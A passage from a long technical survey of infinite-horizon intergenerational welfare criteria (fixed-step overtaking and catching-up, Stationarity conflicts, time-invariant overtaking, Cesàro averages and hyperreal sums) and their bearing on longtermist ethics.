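The fixed-step overtaking rows list only Finite Anonymity because, together with Weak Fixed-Step Consistency, it implies Fixed-step Anonymity. Suppose that P rearranges generations within blocks of length k. For every n, the first nk entries of Px are a reordering of the first nk entries of x, so Finite Anonymity gives (Px)[nk] ~ x[nk]. Since this holds for every n, Weak Fixed-Step Consistency gives Px ~ x, so Fixed-step Anonymity holds.

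Without the clause about ties, Fixed-step Anonymity no longer follows. Kamaga and Kojima point this out for a continuity axiom that, like the first clause, only lets us infer a strict preference from strict preferences at every multiple of k. For example, combining the strict preferences of fixed-step overtaking with the ties of ordinary overtaking gives a transitive relation that satisfies this axiom but leaves the alternating streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) unranked.

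The characterization of utilitarian fixed-step overtaking also has a short proof. Suppose first that a relation satisfies Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity, Partial Translation-Scale Invariance and Weak Fixed-Step Consistency. By the argument about (0, 3) and (1, 2), the relation uses sums to compare any two streams that differ for only finitely many generations. If x has a larger total than y at every multiple of k, then x[nk] ≻ y[nk] for every n, and consistency gives x ≻ y. If the totals tie at every multiple of k, the same reasoning gives x ~ y. The relation therefore keeps every strict preference and every tie of fixed-step overtaking.

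Now suppose instead that a relation keeps all these strict preferences and ties. We have to show that it satisfies the four axioms:

- Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity hold because fixed-step overtaking already has the strict preferences and ties that they require.
- Partial Translation-Scale Invariance concerns streams that are identical after some generation. Fixed-step overtaking ranks all such pairs by their sums over the earlier generations, so the larger relation must do the same, and adding a to both streams does not change the difference between the sums.
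- For Weak Fixed-Step Consistency, suppose that x[nk] ≻ y[nk] for every n. These streams are identical after generation nk, so x must have the larger total at every multiple of k. Fixed-step overtaking then ranks x above y, and so does the larger relation. Ties work in the same way.

Kamaga and Kojima prove the S-overtaking theorems by building on those for ordinary overtaking. Suppose Px overtakes Qy, where P and Q are fixed-step permutations. Then Px ≻ Qy by the earlier theorems, and x ~ Px and y ~ Qy by Fixed-step Anonymity, so x ≻ y by transitivity.

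### Asheim and Banerjee's general setting

The proof for fixed-step overtaking works for any proliferating sequence of complete, Paretian and anonymous finite rankings, not only those based on sums. Instead of Hammond Equity or Partial Translation-Scale Invariance, it requires only that the relation extend the ranking for two generations. The proof needs Strong Pareto only for gains to finitely many generations, because Weak Fixed-Step Consistency extends it to gains for infinitely many.

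According to the abstract of *Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up*, the axiomatizations for this general setting use weaker axioms than those in the earlier literature, and one case is new.

Asheim and colleagues characterize a different criterion, time-invariant overtaking, in the same general setting. It ranks x above y if x is better on some finite set of generations and on every finite set that contains it. In the utilitarian case, they replace Strong Pareto with Finite Pareto, which covers only gains to finitely many generations. Their invariance axiom is also weaker than Partial Translation-Scale Invariance, because it lets us add utilities only within a finite set that includes every generation whose utility differs between the streams. These weaker axioms, together with Finite Anonymity and a continuity axiom, still imply Strong Pareto.

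### Why Strong Consistency has to go

Strong Consistency ranks more pairs of streams than Weak Consistency does, but no social welfare relation satisfies it together with Strong Pareto and Fixed-step Anonymity. Banerjee noticed in 2006 that utilitarian catching-up and all its extensions violate Fixed-step Anonymity. Kamaga and Kojima showed the general impossibility, which does not depend on utilitarianism or leximin.

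The proof uses the alternating streams x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and goes as follows:

1. If n is even, the first n entries of x and y contain equally many 1s. By Finite Anonymity, which Fixed-step Anonymity implies, x[n] ~ y[n].
2. If n is odd, x has one more 1 than y. For n = 5, the heads are (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Swapping generations 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, turns the head of y into (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which is equally good. The head of x is the same except that generation 5 has 1 instead of 0, so Strong Pareto gives x[5] ≻ y[5]. The same argument works for every odd n.
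3. So x[n] ≿ y[n] for every n, with a strict preference for infinitely many n. Strong Consistency gives x ≻ y.
4. Fixed-step Anonymity gives x ~ y, which contradicts step 3.

The proof needs only the utilities 0 and 1, so restricting the range of utilities cannot avoid the conflict. Finite Anonymity is enough for the first three steps, and it is compatible with the other two axioms, since ordinary catching-up satisfies all three. Kamaga and Kojima therefore describe the choice between Fixed-step Anonymity and Strong Consistency as a branching point in the search for more selective rankings.

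### How fixed-step catching-up escapes

Despite its name, fixed-step catching-up satisfies the first clause of Strong Consistency but not the whole axiom. If x[n] ≿ y[n] for every n from generation N onwards, then the head of x is at least as good as the head of y at every multiple of N, so fixed-step catching-up ranks x at least as high as y.

It violates the second clause, because it ranks x strictly above y only if no step length makes y at least as good throughout. For the alternating pair, x is at least as good at every generation and y is at least as good at every even-numbered generation, so the two streams tie. To be strictly better, x must lead at infinitely many multiples of every whole number, not just at infinitely many generations.

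Fixed-step catching-up therefore ranks one stream at least as good as another whenever ordinary catching-up does, but it turns some of ordinary catching-up's strict preferences into ties. It also extends fixed-step overtaking, so by the characterization theorems it satisfies Strong Pareto, Fixed-step Anonymity and Weak Fixed-Step Consistency.

### How much Pareto the conflict needs

The impossibility proof uses Strong Pareto only for a gain to a single generation. In 2013, Kamaga asked whether a weaker Pareto axiom would remove the conflict. Under his generalized axiom, N-Pareto, x is ranked above y whenever no generation is worse off in x and the generations that are better off form one of the groups in a given family N. This is Strong Pareto if N contains every non-empty group of generations, and Weak Pareto if N contains only the group of all generations, so that the axiom applies only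 when everyone gains.

Kamaga also uses a weaker consistency axiom, Restricted Strong Preference Consistency. It resembles the second clause of Strong Consistency, but the comparisons of heads must hold for every common continuation, not just when zeros follow. Kamaga and Kojima showed in 2010 that this axiom and Fixed-step Anonymity are compatible with Weak Pareto, but not with a Pareto axiom for gains to single generations. Kamaga proved in 2013 that the two axioms are compatible with N-Pareto if and only if every group in N contains more than one generation, so the conflict arises only when N-Pareto requires sensitivity to a single generation's gain.

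To show that larger groups cause no conflict, Kamaga constructs a relation that ranks x above y if some fixed-step rearrangement of x makes at least two generations better off than in y and none worse off. It ranks x and y as equal if such a rearrangement turns x into y. This works when utilities can only be 0 or 1, but the relation satisfies the consistency axiom only vacuously, because the axiom never applies to two different streams. Suppose that the heads of x are at least as good as those of y for every n, whatever follows them. With n = 1, the streams can differ only for generation 1, so two generations cannot gain, and x₁ = y₁. The same argument then applies to each later generation in turn, so x and y are identical. Kamaga acknowledges this shortcoming and leaves open whether a relation that satisfies the axiom non-vacuously could prove the theorem.

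Kamaga states the theorem for all real-valued utilities, but it fails once there are three utility levels. Let x = (1, 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and y = (1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). With any common continuation, the heads of length n are equally good for n = 1 and every even n. For n = 3, the heads are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 0). Swapping generations 2 and 3 in the first head gives (1, 2, 1), which is equally good and makes both generations better off than in (1, 1, 0). A Pareto axiom for pairs of generations therefore ranks the head of x higher, and the same argument works for every later odd n. The consistency axiom then gives x ≻ y, while Fixed-step Anonymity gives x ~ y.

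A generation at an intermediate level thus lets us turn one generation's gain into gains for two, and more intermediate levels let us spread it over any finite number of generations. With real-valued utilities, the conflict therefore arises whenever N contains a finite group. It does not arise if N contains only infinite groups, which we can show by changing Kamaga's construction to require infinitely many gains instead of two. The consistency axiom again holds only vacuously, because two streams with a common continuation have the same utilities in every later block, and no rearrangement within those blocks can produce gains without losses.

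## The price of fixed-step equality, and its place in the ethics of the far future, 2010 to 2025

Any criterion that satisfies Strong Pareto and Fixed-step Anonymity violates Stationarity, so adding the same first generation to two streams can change their ranking. The alternating streams are enough to prove this. Asheim and colleagues raised it as an objection in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*.

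### What a delay costs

Suppose we delay (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) by one generation, giving the first generation 0 and moving the original utilities one place later. The result is (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is as good as the original stream under Fixed-step Anonymity.

A second delay gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Swapping generations 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on turns this into (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is equally good. But that stream is the same as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) except that generation 2 has 0 instead of 1, so Strong Pareto ranks it lower. The second delay is therefore as bad as losing one unit. A third would make no difference, a fourth would be as bad as losing another unit, and so on.

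This violates stationarity, because the second comparison is the first with a 0 added at the start of both streams. Blocks are counted from generation 1, so adding a generation at the front moves all the others along by one place, and neighbors who shared a block may end up in different ones.

Stationarity has an awkward consequence of its own. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) reports Dutta's 2008 proof that a relation satisfying Strong Pareto and Stationarity must rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) strictly above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), in which the good generations come one period later, if it compares them at all. Suppose (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) were at least as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By Stationarity, putting a 0 in front of both would preserve the ranking, so (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) would be at least as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and therefore at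 least as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). But the first and last of these streams differ only in that generation 1 has one unit less in the first, so Strong Pareto ranks the first strictly lower.

Some criteria fall under the first option, including one that Jonsson and Voorneveld characterized in 2018. It compares discounted totals in the limit as discounting vanishes. With a discount factor d, the first delay lowers the total by 1 − d + d² − ..., which equals 1/(1 + d) and approaches 1/2 as d approaches 1. The second delay lowers it by d times as much, which also approaches 1/2. This criterion spreads the loss evenly over the delays, but gives up the equality that motivated Fixed-step Anonymity.

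### Changing plans

The argument for Stationarity in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* is that planners need it for time consistency if they use the same criterion at every date. Here is an example with two plans:

- Plan A: (0, 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- Plan B: (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

At every even generation, A's running total is 1/2 higher, so all three fixed-step criteria rank A above B. Once generation 1 has passed, with utility 0 under either plan, the remaining streams are (1/2, 0, 1, 0, ...) for A and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) for B. Counting in pairs from generation 2, B is now 1/2 ahead at the end of every pair, so the criteria rank B above A. Leximin's ranking reverses too. These reversals occur even though the only change is that a generation unaffected by the choice has passed.

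The planners could avoid the reversal by always counting blocks from the original first generation. But then two societies with the same possible futures might rank them differently because they began counting at different dates.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra argue that we should sometimes give up Stationarity for the sake of equity. They consider complete rankings that give each stream a number. Suppose such a ranking is continuous and satisfies Strong Pareto and Stationarity. If it ranks one stream strictly above another and the utilities in both converge, then the utilities before some finite date determine which stream ranks higher.

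The reasoning is easiest to follow for constant streams. Stationarity lets us work out a stream's value from the first generation's utility and the value of the rest. If we start with utility 1 for ever and put generations with utility 0.4 in front, one at a time, the value falls towards that of a constant 0.4. If we start with 0 for ever and put generations with 0.6 in front, the value rises towards that of a constant 0.6. With enough generations in front, the second stream ranks higher, even though everyone after them has 0 instead of 1. A second theorem shows that numerical rankings of this kind cannot satisfy both Stationarity and Finite Anonymity, even under much weaker versions of continuity and Pareto.

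These theorems do not apply to criteria that leave some pairs of streams unranked, such as ordinary overtaking, which satisfies Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and Stationarity together. The paper's more general defense is that planners with non-stationary preferences can still be rational if they foresee their later preferences and choose the best plan they will actually follow. Maximin, which compares streams only by their worst-off generations, is also non-stationary. It ranks (0, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 2, 2, ...) as equal, but ranks the second higher once generation 1 has gone.

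I think this defense helps maximin more than the fixed-step criteria. Maximin's ranking changes because the worst-off generation is no longer among those being compared, which is at least a fact about someone's welfare. The fixed-step ranking switches from A to B because the blocks have moved. A weaker form of anonymity could avoid the problem, but Demichelis and colleagues show that Stationarity allows little anonymity beyond Finite Anonymity.

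### The same shuffle for both streams

The fixed-step criteria also depend on the order in which we list the generations. Asheim and colleagues compare x = (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and rearrange both streams in the same way. Each generation keeps its utility, and only its place in the list changes. The first shuffle below swaps neighboring generations. The second moves generation 2 to first place, the remaining even-numbered generations two places earlier, and the odd-numbered generations two places later.

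| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of x, original order | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Lead of x, neighbors swapped | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lead of x, second shuffle | −1 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 |

In the original order, x is always ahead. After the swap, ordinary overtaking no longer ranks the pair, but the fixed-step criteria still rank x above y. After the second shuffle, which is not a fixed-step permutation, y is always ahead, and both kinds of criteria rank y above x.

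Whether this matters depends on what a stream's entries represent. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber 2022) distinguishes streams with one representative for each generation from streams that list individual people. Time orders the generations, but the people within a generation have no natural order.

Suppose the first generation has one person and each later generation has two. Let x be (1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | ...) and y be (0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ...), where bars separate generations. As lists of people, these are the alternating streams, so the fixed-step criteria rank them as equal. If we reverse the order within each pair, x becomes (1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ...) and y becomes (0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | ...), and x's running total is now 2 ahead at every even position. Adding up utilities within each generation gives (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...), so x is better by 1. A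 fixed-step criterion can therefore give an arbitrary answer if we apply it to people instead of generations.

For generations, however, ignoring the order of time has its own drawback. A commenter on West (2015), *Problems and solutions in infinite ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered two streams that repeat every thousand generations. In the first, 999 generations in each thousand have utility 1 and one has 0. The second swaps these utilities. Each stream has infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so a single shuffle applied to both can turn each into the other. Anyone who thinks that applying the same shuffle to both streams should never affect their ranking must call these streams equal or leave them unranked. The commenter accepted this for people in an endless line at one moment, but not for successive generations. Ordinary and fixed-step overtaking both rank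 the first stream higher, which seems right.

### Time-invariant overtaking

Asheim and colleagues designed time-invariant overtaking to avoid any dependence on the order of generations. The better stream must be ahead on some finite set of generations and on every finite set that contains it, and these sets need not be initial segments of the stream.

Let u = (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and v = (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...). Generation 1 is better off by 2 in u. All later generations are worse off, by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and any finite number of these losses adds up to less than 1. So on every finite set of generations that includes generation 1, the total for u exceeds the total for v by more than 1. Leximin also ranks u above v on these sets, because generation 1 has −1 in v and every utility in u is positive.

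Under utilitarianism, the criterion can rank two streams if either the gains or the losses have a finite total, unless the totals are equal and there are infinitely many gains and losses. It cannot rank two streams when both totals are infinite, as with the alternating pair, the pair in the table above and the streams that repeat every thousand generations.

Asheim and colleagues also prove that no criterion of the overtaking type can rank more pairs of streams without depending on the order of the periods. Whenever time-invariant overtaking leaves x and y unranked, one rearrangement of the periods, applied to both streams, puts x ahead in every initial segment, and another puts y ahead in every initial segment.

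| | Ordinary overtaking | Fixed-step overtaking | Time-invariant overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies Stationarity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranking survives the same fixed-step shuffle of both streams | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking survives any shuffle of both streams | No | No | Yes |
| Alternating pair | Unranked | Equal | Unranked |
| 999 good generations in each thousand against 1 | Ranked | Ranked | Unranked |

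For generations in time, the limitation in the last row seems serious to me. Most policies for the far future would cause gains and losses that recur without end, and under utilitarianism, time-invariant overtaking cannot rank such policies.

One might instead try to make the fixed-step class less arbitrary by treating as many rearrangements as neutral as Strong Pareto allows, but Lauwers proved in 2012 that nobody can write down such a largest class, which would have to settle every conflict like the one between the two ways of pairing neighbors. We can therefore always enlarge a class that we can describe, including the fixed-step one, without violating Strong Pareto, and the axioms do not determine where to stop.

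### Anonymity without Strong Pareto

*Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys overtaking alongside averages, hyperreal numbers and criteria that focus on the worst-off. Much of the recent work keeps a strong form of anonymity and weakens Pareto, whereas the fixed-step criteria do the opposite.

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber take this approach furthest. When population sizes differ, the tenth person in one stream may belong to a different generation from the tenth person in the other, and we have no natural way to match people. They therefore treat all rearrangements as neutral. Their criterion lists people from the worst-off upwards, ignoring anyone with infinitely many people below them, and then compares sums along these lists. They also consider a version of catching-up that counts people by rank instead of by date. In the published version,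 *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (2024), they report that the main criterion selects an efficient and sustainable path in Ramsey's model of saving.

The criterion ranks the alternating streams as equal, as the fixed-step criteria do. But because infinitely many generations in each stream have 0, the generations with 1 don't count, and both streams are only as good as one in which everyone has 0. Few utilitarians will accept that the same is true of a stream in which 999 of every thousand generations have 1.

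Kensei Nakamura's *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* instead ranks streams by their long-run average utility. The alternating streams each average 1/2, and the two 1,000-generation streams average 0.999 and 0.001. The criterion satisfies only a weak Pareto axiom, under which a stream is better if everyone gains by at least some fixed amount. A gain to any finite number of generations does not change the average.

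Some bounded streams have no long-run average because their running average keeps rising and falling. Nakamura uses catching-up and fixed-step catching-up to limit how a complete, continuous ranking may treat such streams. One theorem describes the rankings that give x at least as high a value as y whenever catching-up ranks x at least as high as y. Another does the same for fixed-step catching-up. Nakamura describes a trade-off between the two classes and leaves their exact relationship to future work.

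The two classes are the same. Suppose x's total is at least y's at every multiple of k. Because utilities are bounded, x can fall behind only by a limited amount between those points. If we raise every utility in x by a fixed amount, however small, the accumulated gain eventually exceeds that limit, so the raised stream is at least as good as y by ordinary catching-up. Its value must then be at least y's, and by continuity the same holds for x. The theorems use different monotonicity conditions, but a similar argument shows that these coincide here. Block lengths matter for fine comparisons between totals, which long-run averages are too coarse to reflect.

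### Overtaking and hyperreal sums

Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps both the fine comparisons and Strong Pareto by giving infinite sums values in the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities. The value of a stream is the hyperreal number that its sequence of running totals represents. For example, (1, 1, 1, ...) has running totals 1, 2, 3, ..., which represent the infinite number ω, and (2, 2, 2, ...) has the value 2ω.

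One such number is greater than another if its sequence is greater on a "large" set of positions, so comparing them requires a rule for which sets are large. An ultrafilter is a rule under which, for every set of positions, either the set or its complement is large. There are many ultrafilters, and nobody can fully specify one, so Ord treats a claim as determinately true only if it holds for all of them. He notes that this gives exactly the same ranking of streams as utilitarian overtaking.

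Overtaking does not rank (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). With an ultrafilter, the first stream is better by 1 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd numbers, and the two are equal if it contains the set of even numbers. Delaying the first stream by two periods always lowers its value by 1, but the ultrafilter determines whether the first or the second delay causes the loss.

The same reasoning gives an exact counterpart for utilitarian fixed-step overtaking if we consider only ultrafilters for which the multiples of each whole number form a large set. This restriction amounts to assuming that ω is divisible by every whole number. One stream is better on all of these ultrafilters exactly when, for some k, it leads at every multiple of k. The fixed-step criteria therefore rest on the divisibility assumption, which seems rather optional, since nothing about an endless future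 suggests that the number of generations is even.

### What longtermists can use

Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among our most important moral tasks, and many of them reject discounting. For them, the most useful feature of fixed-step overtaking is that it ranks any two streams that eventually repeat. If the block length is a multiple of both cycle lengths, then once both streams repeat, the difference between their totals changes by the same amount in every block. If that amount is not zero, one stream eventually stays ahead, and if it is zero, the difference at the end of each block stays constant and determines the ranking. The leximin version also ranks all such pairs, because the difference between the streams in the number of generations at each utility level also changes by a constant amount per block.

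Suppose a policy lowers utility by 2 units a year in the first ten years of each century and raises it by 1 unit a year in the other ninety, compared with no change. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the first century's losses are worth about 15.4 units and its gains about 12.1, so the policy is worse than no change. Under utilitarian fixed-step overtaking, the policy is better because it brings a net gain of 70 units per century.

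Ordinary overtaking accepts it as well. The two criteria differ only when the gains and losses in each cycle cancel out. In that case, fixed-step overtaking would rank the policy as equal to no change, ordinary overtaking could not rank it, and catching-up would reject it because the losses come first in each century. Fixed-step overtaking gives the most sensible answer here. But if one of the plans also brings a one-off gain, the answer can depend on where the blocks begin, as it did for plans A and B.

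The choice between sums and leximin usually matters much more than whether the step is fixed. Suppose the present generation can give up 1,000 units of utility to make every later generation better off by 0.001. Utilitarian overtaking ranks this sacrifice as an improvement, with or without a fixed step, because the small gains eventually add up to more than 1,000. If everyone would otherwise have the same utility, leximin ranks the sacrifice as worse, however large the gains to later generations.

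The criteria also don't cover risk, although most longtermist arguments concern probabilities. The obvious remedy is to replace each generation's utility with its expected utility, but under leximin this can make a gamble better than every outcome it could lead to. Suppose a fair coin decides between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Leximin fixed-step overtaking ranks these outcomes as equal. But each generation's expected utility is 1/2, and leximin ranks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) above both outcomes. Comparing sums of utility instead avoids this problem, but then even a minute chance of a small permanent benefit outweighs any finite loss.

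The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On infinite ethics*, considers lotteries over infinite outcomes an especially hard part of the subject, and thinks that infinite cases challenge some of the principles behind longtermism. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues more radically, in the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi, that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

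Population size raises a separate problem. Suppose every generation has one person with utility 1 in one future and two such people in another. If we list utilities person by person, both streams are (1, 1, 1, ...) and the futures are equally good. If we list the total for each generation, the second future's stream is (2, 2, 2, ...) and that future is better. We have to decide whether extra happy people make the world better before we can write down the streams, and the fixed-step criteria don't settle that question.

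Finally, some cosmological theories suggest that infinitely many people may be alive at the same time. Listing generations in order of time then no longer works, because a single generation may have infinite total utility. We could instead count people outwards from some point in space, as Ord does with hyperreal sums. But the result can depend on the starting point, and physicists know of no point that would be a better choice than any other.
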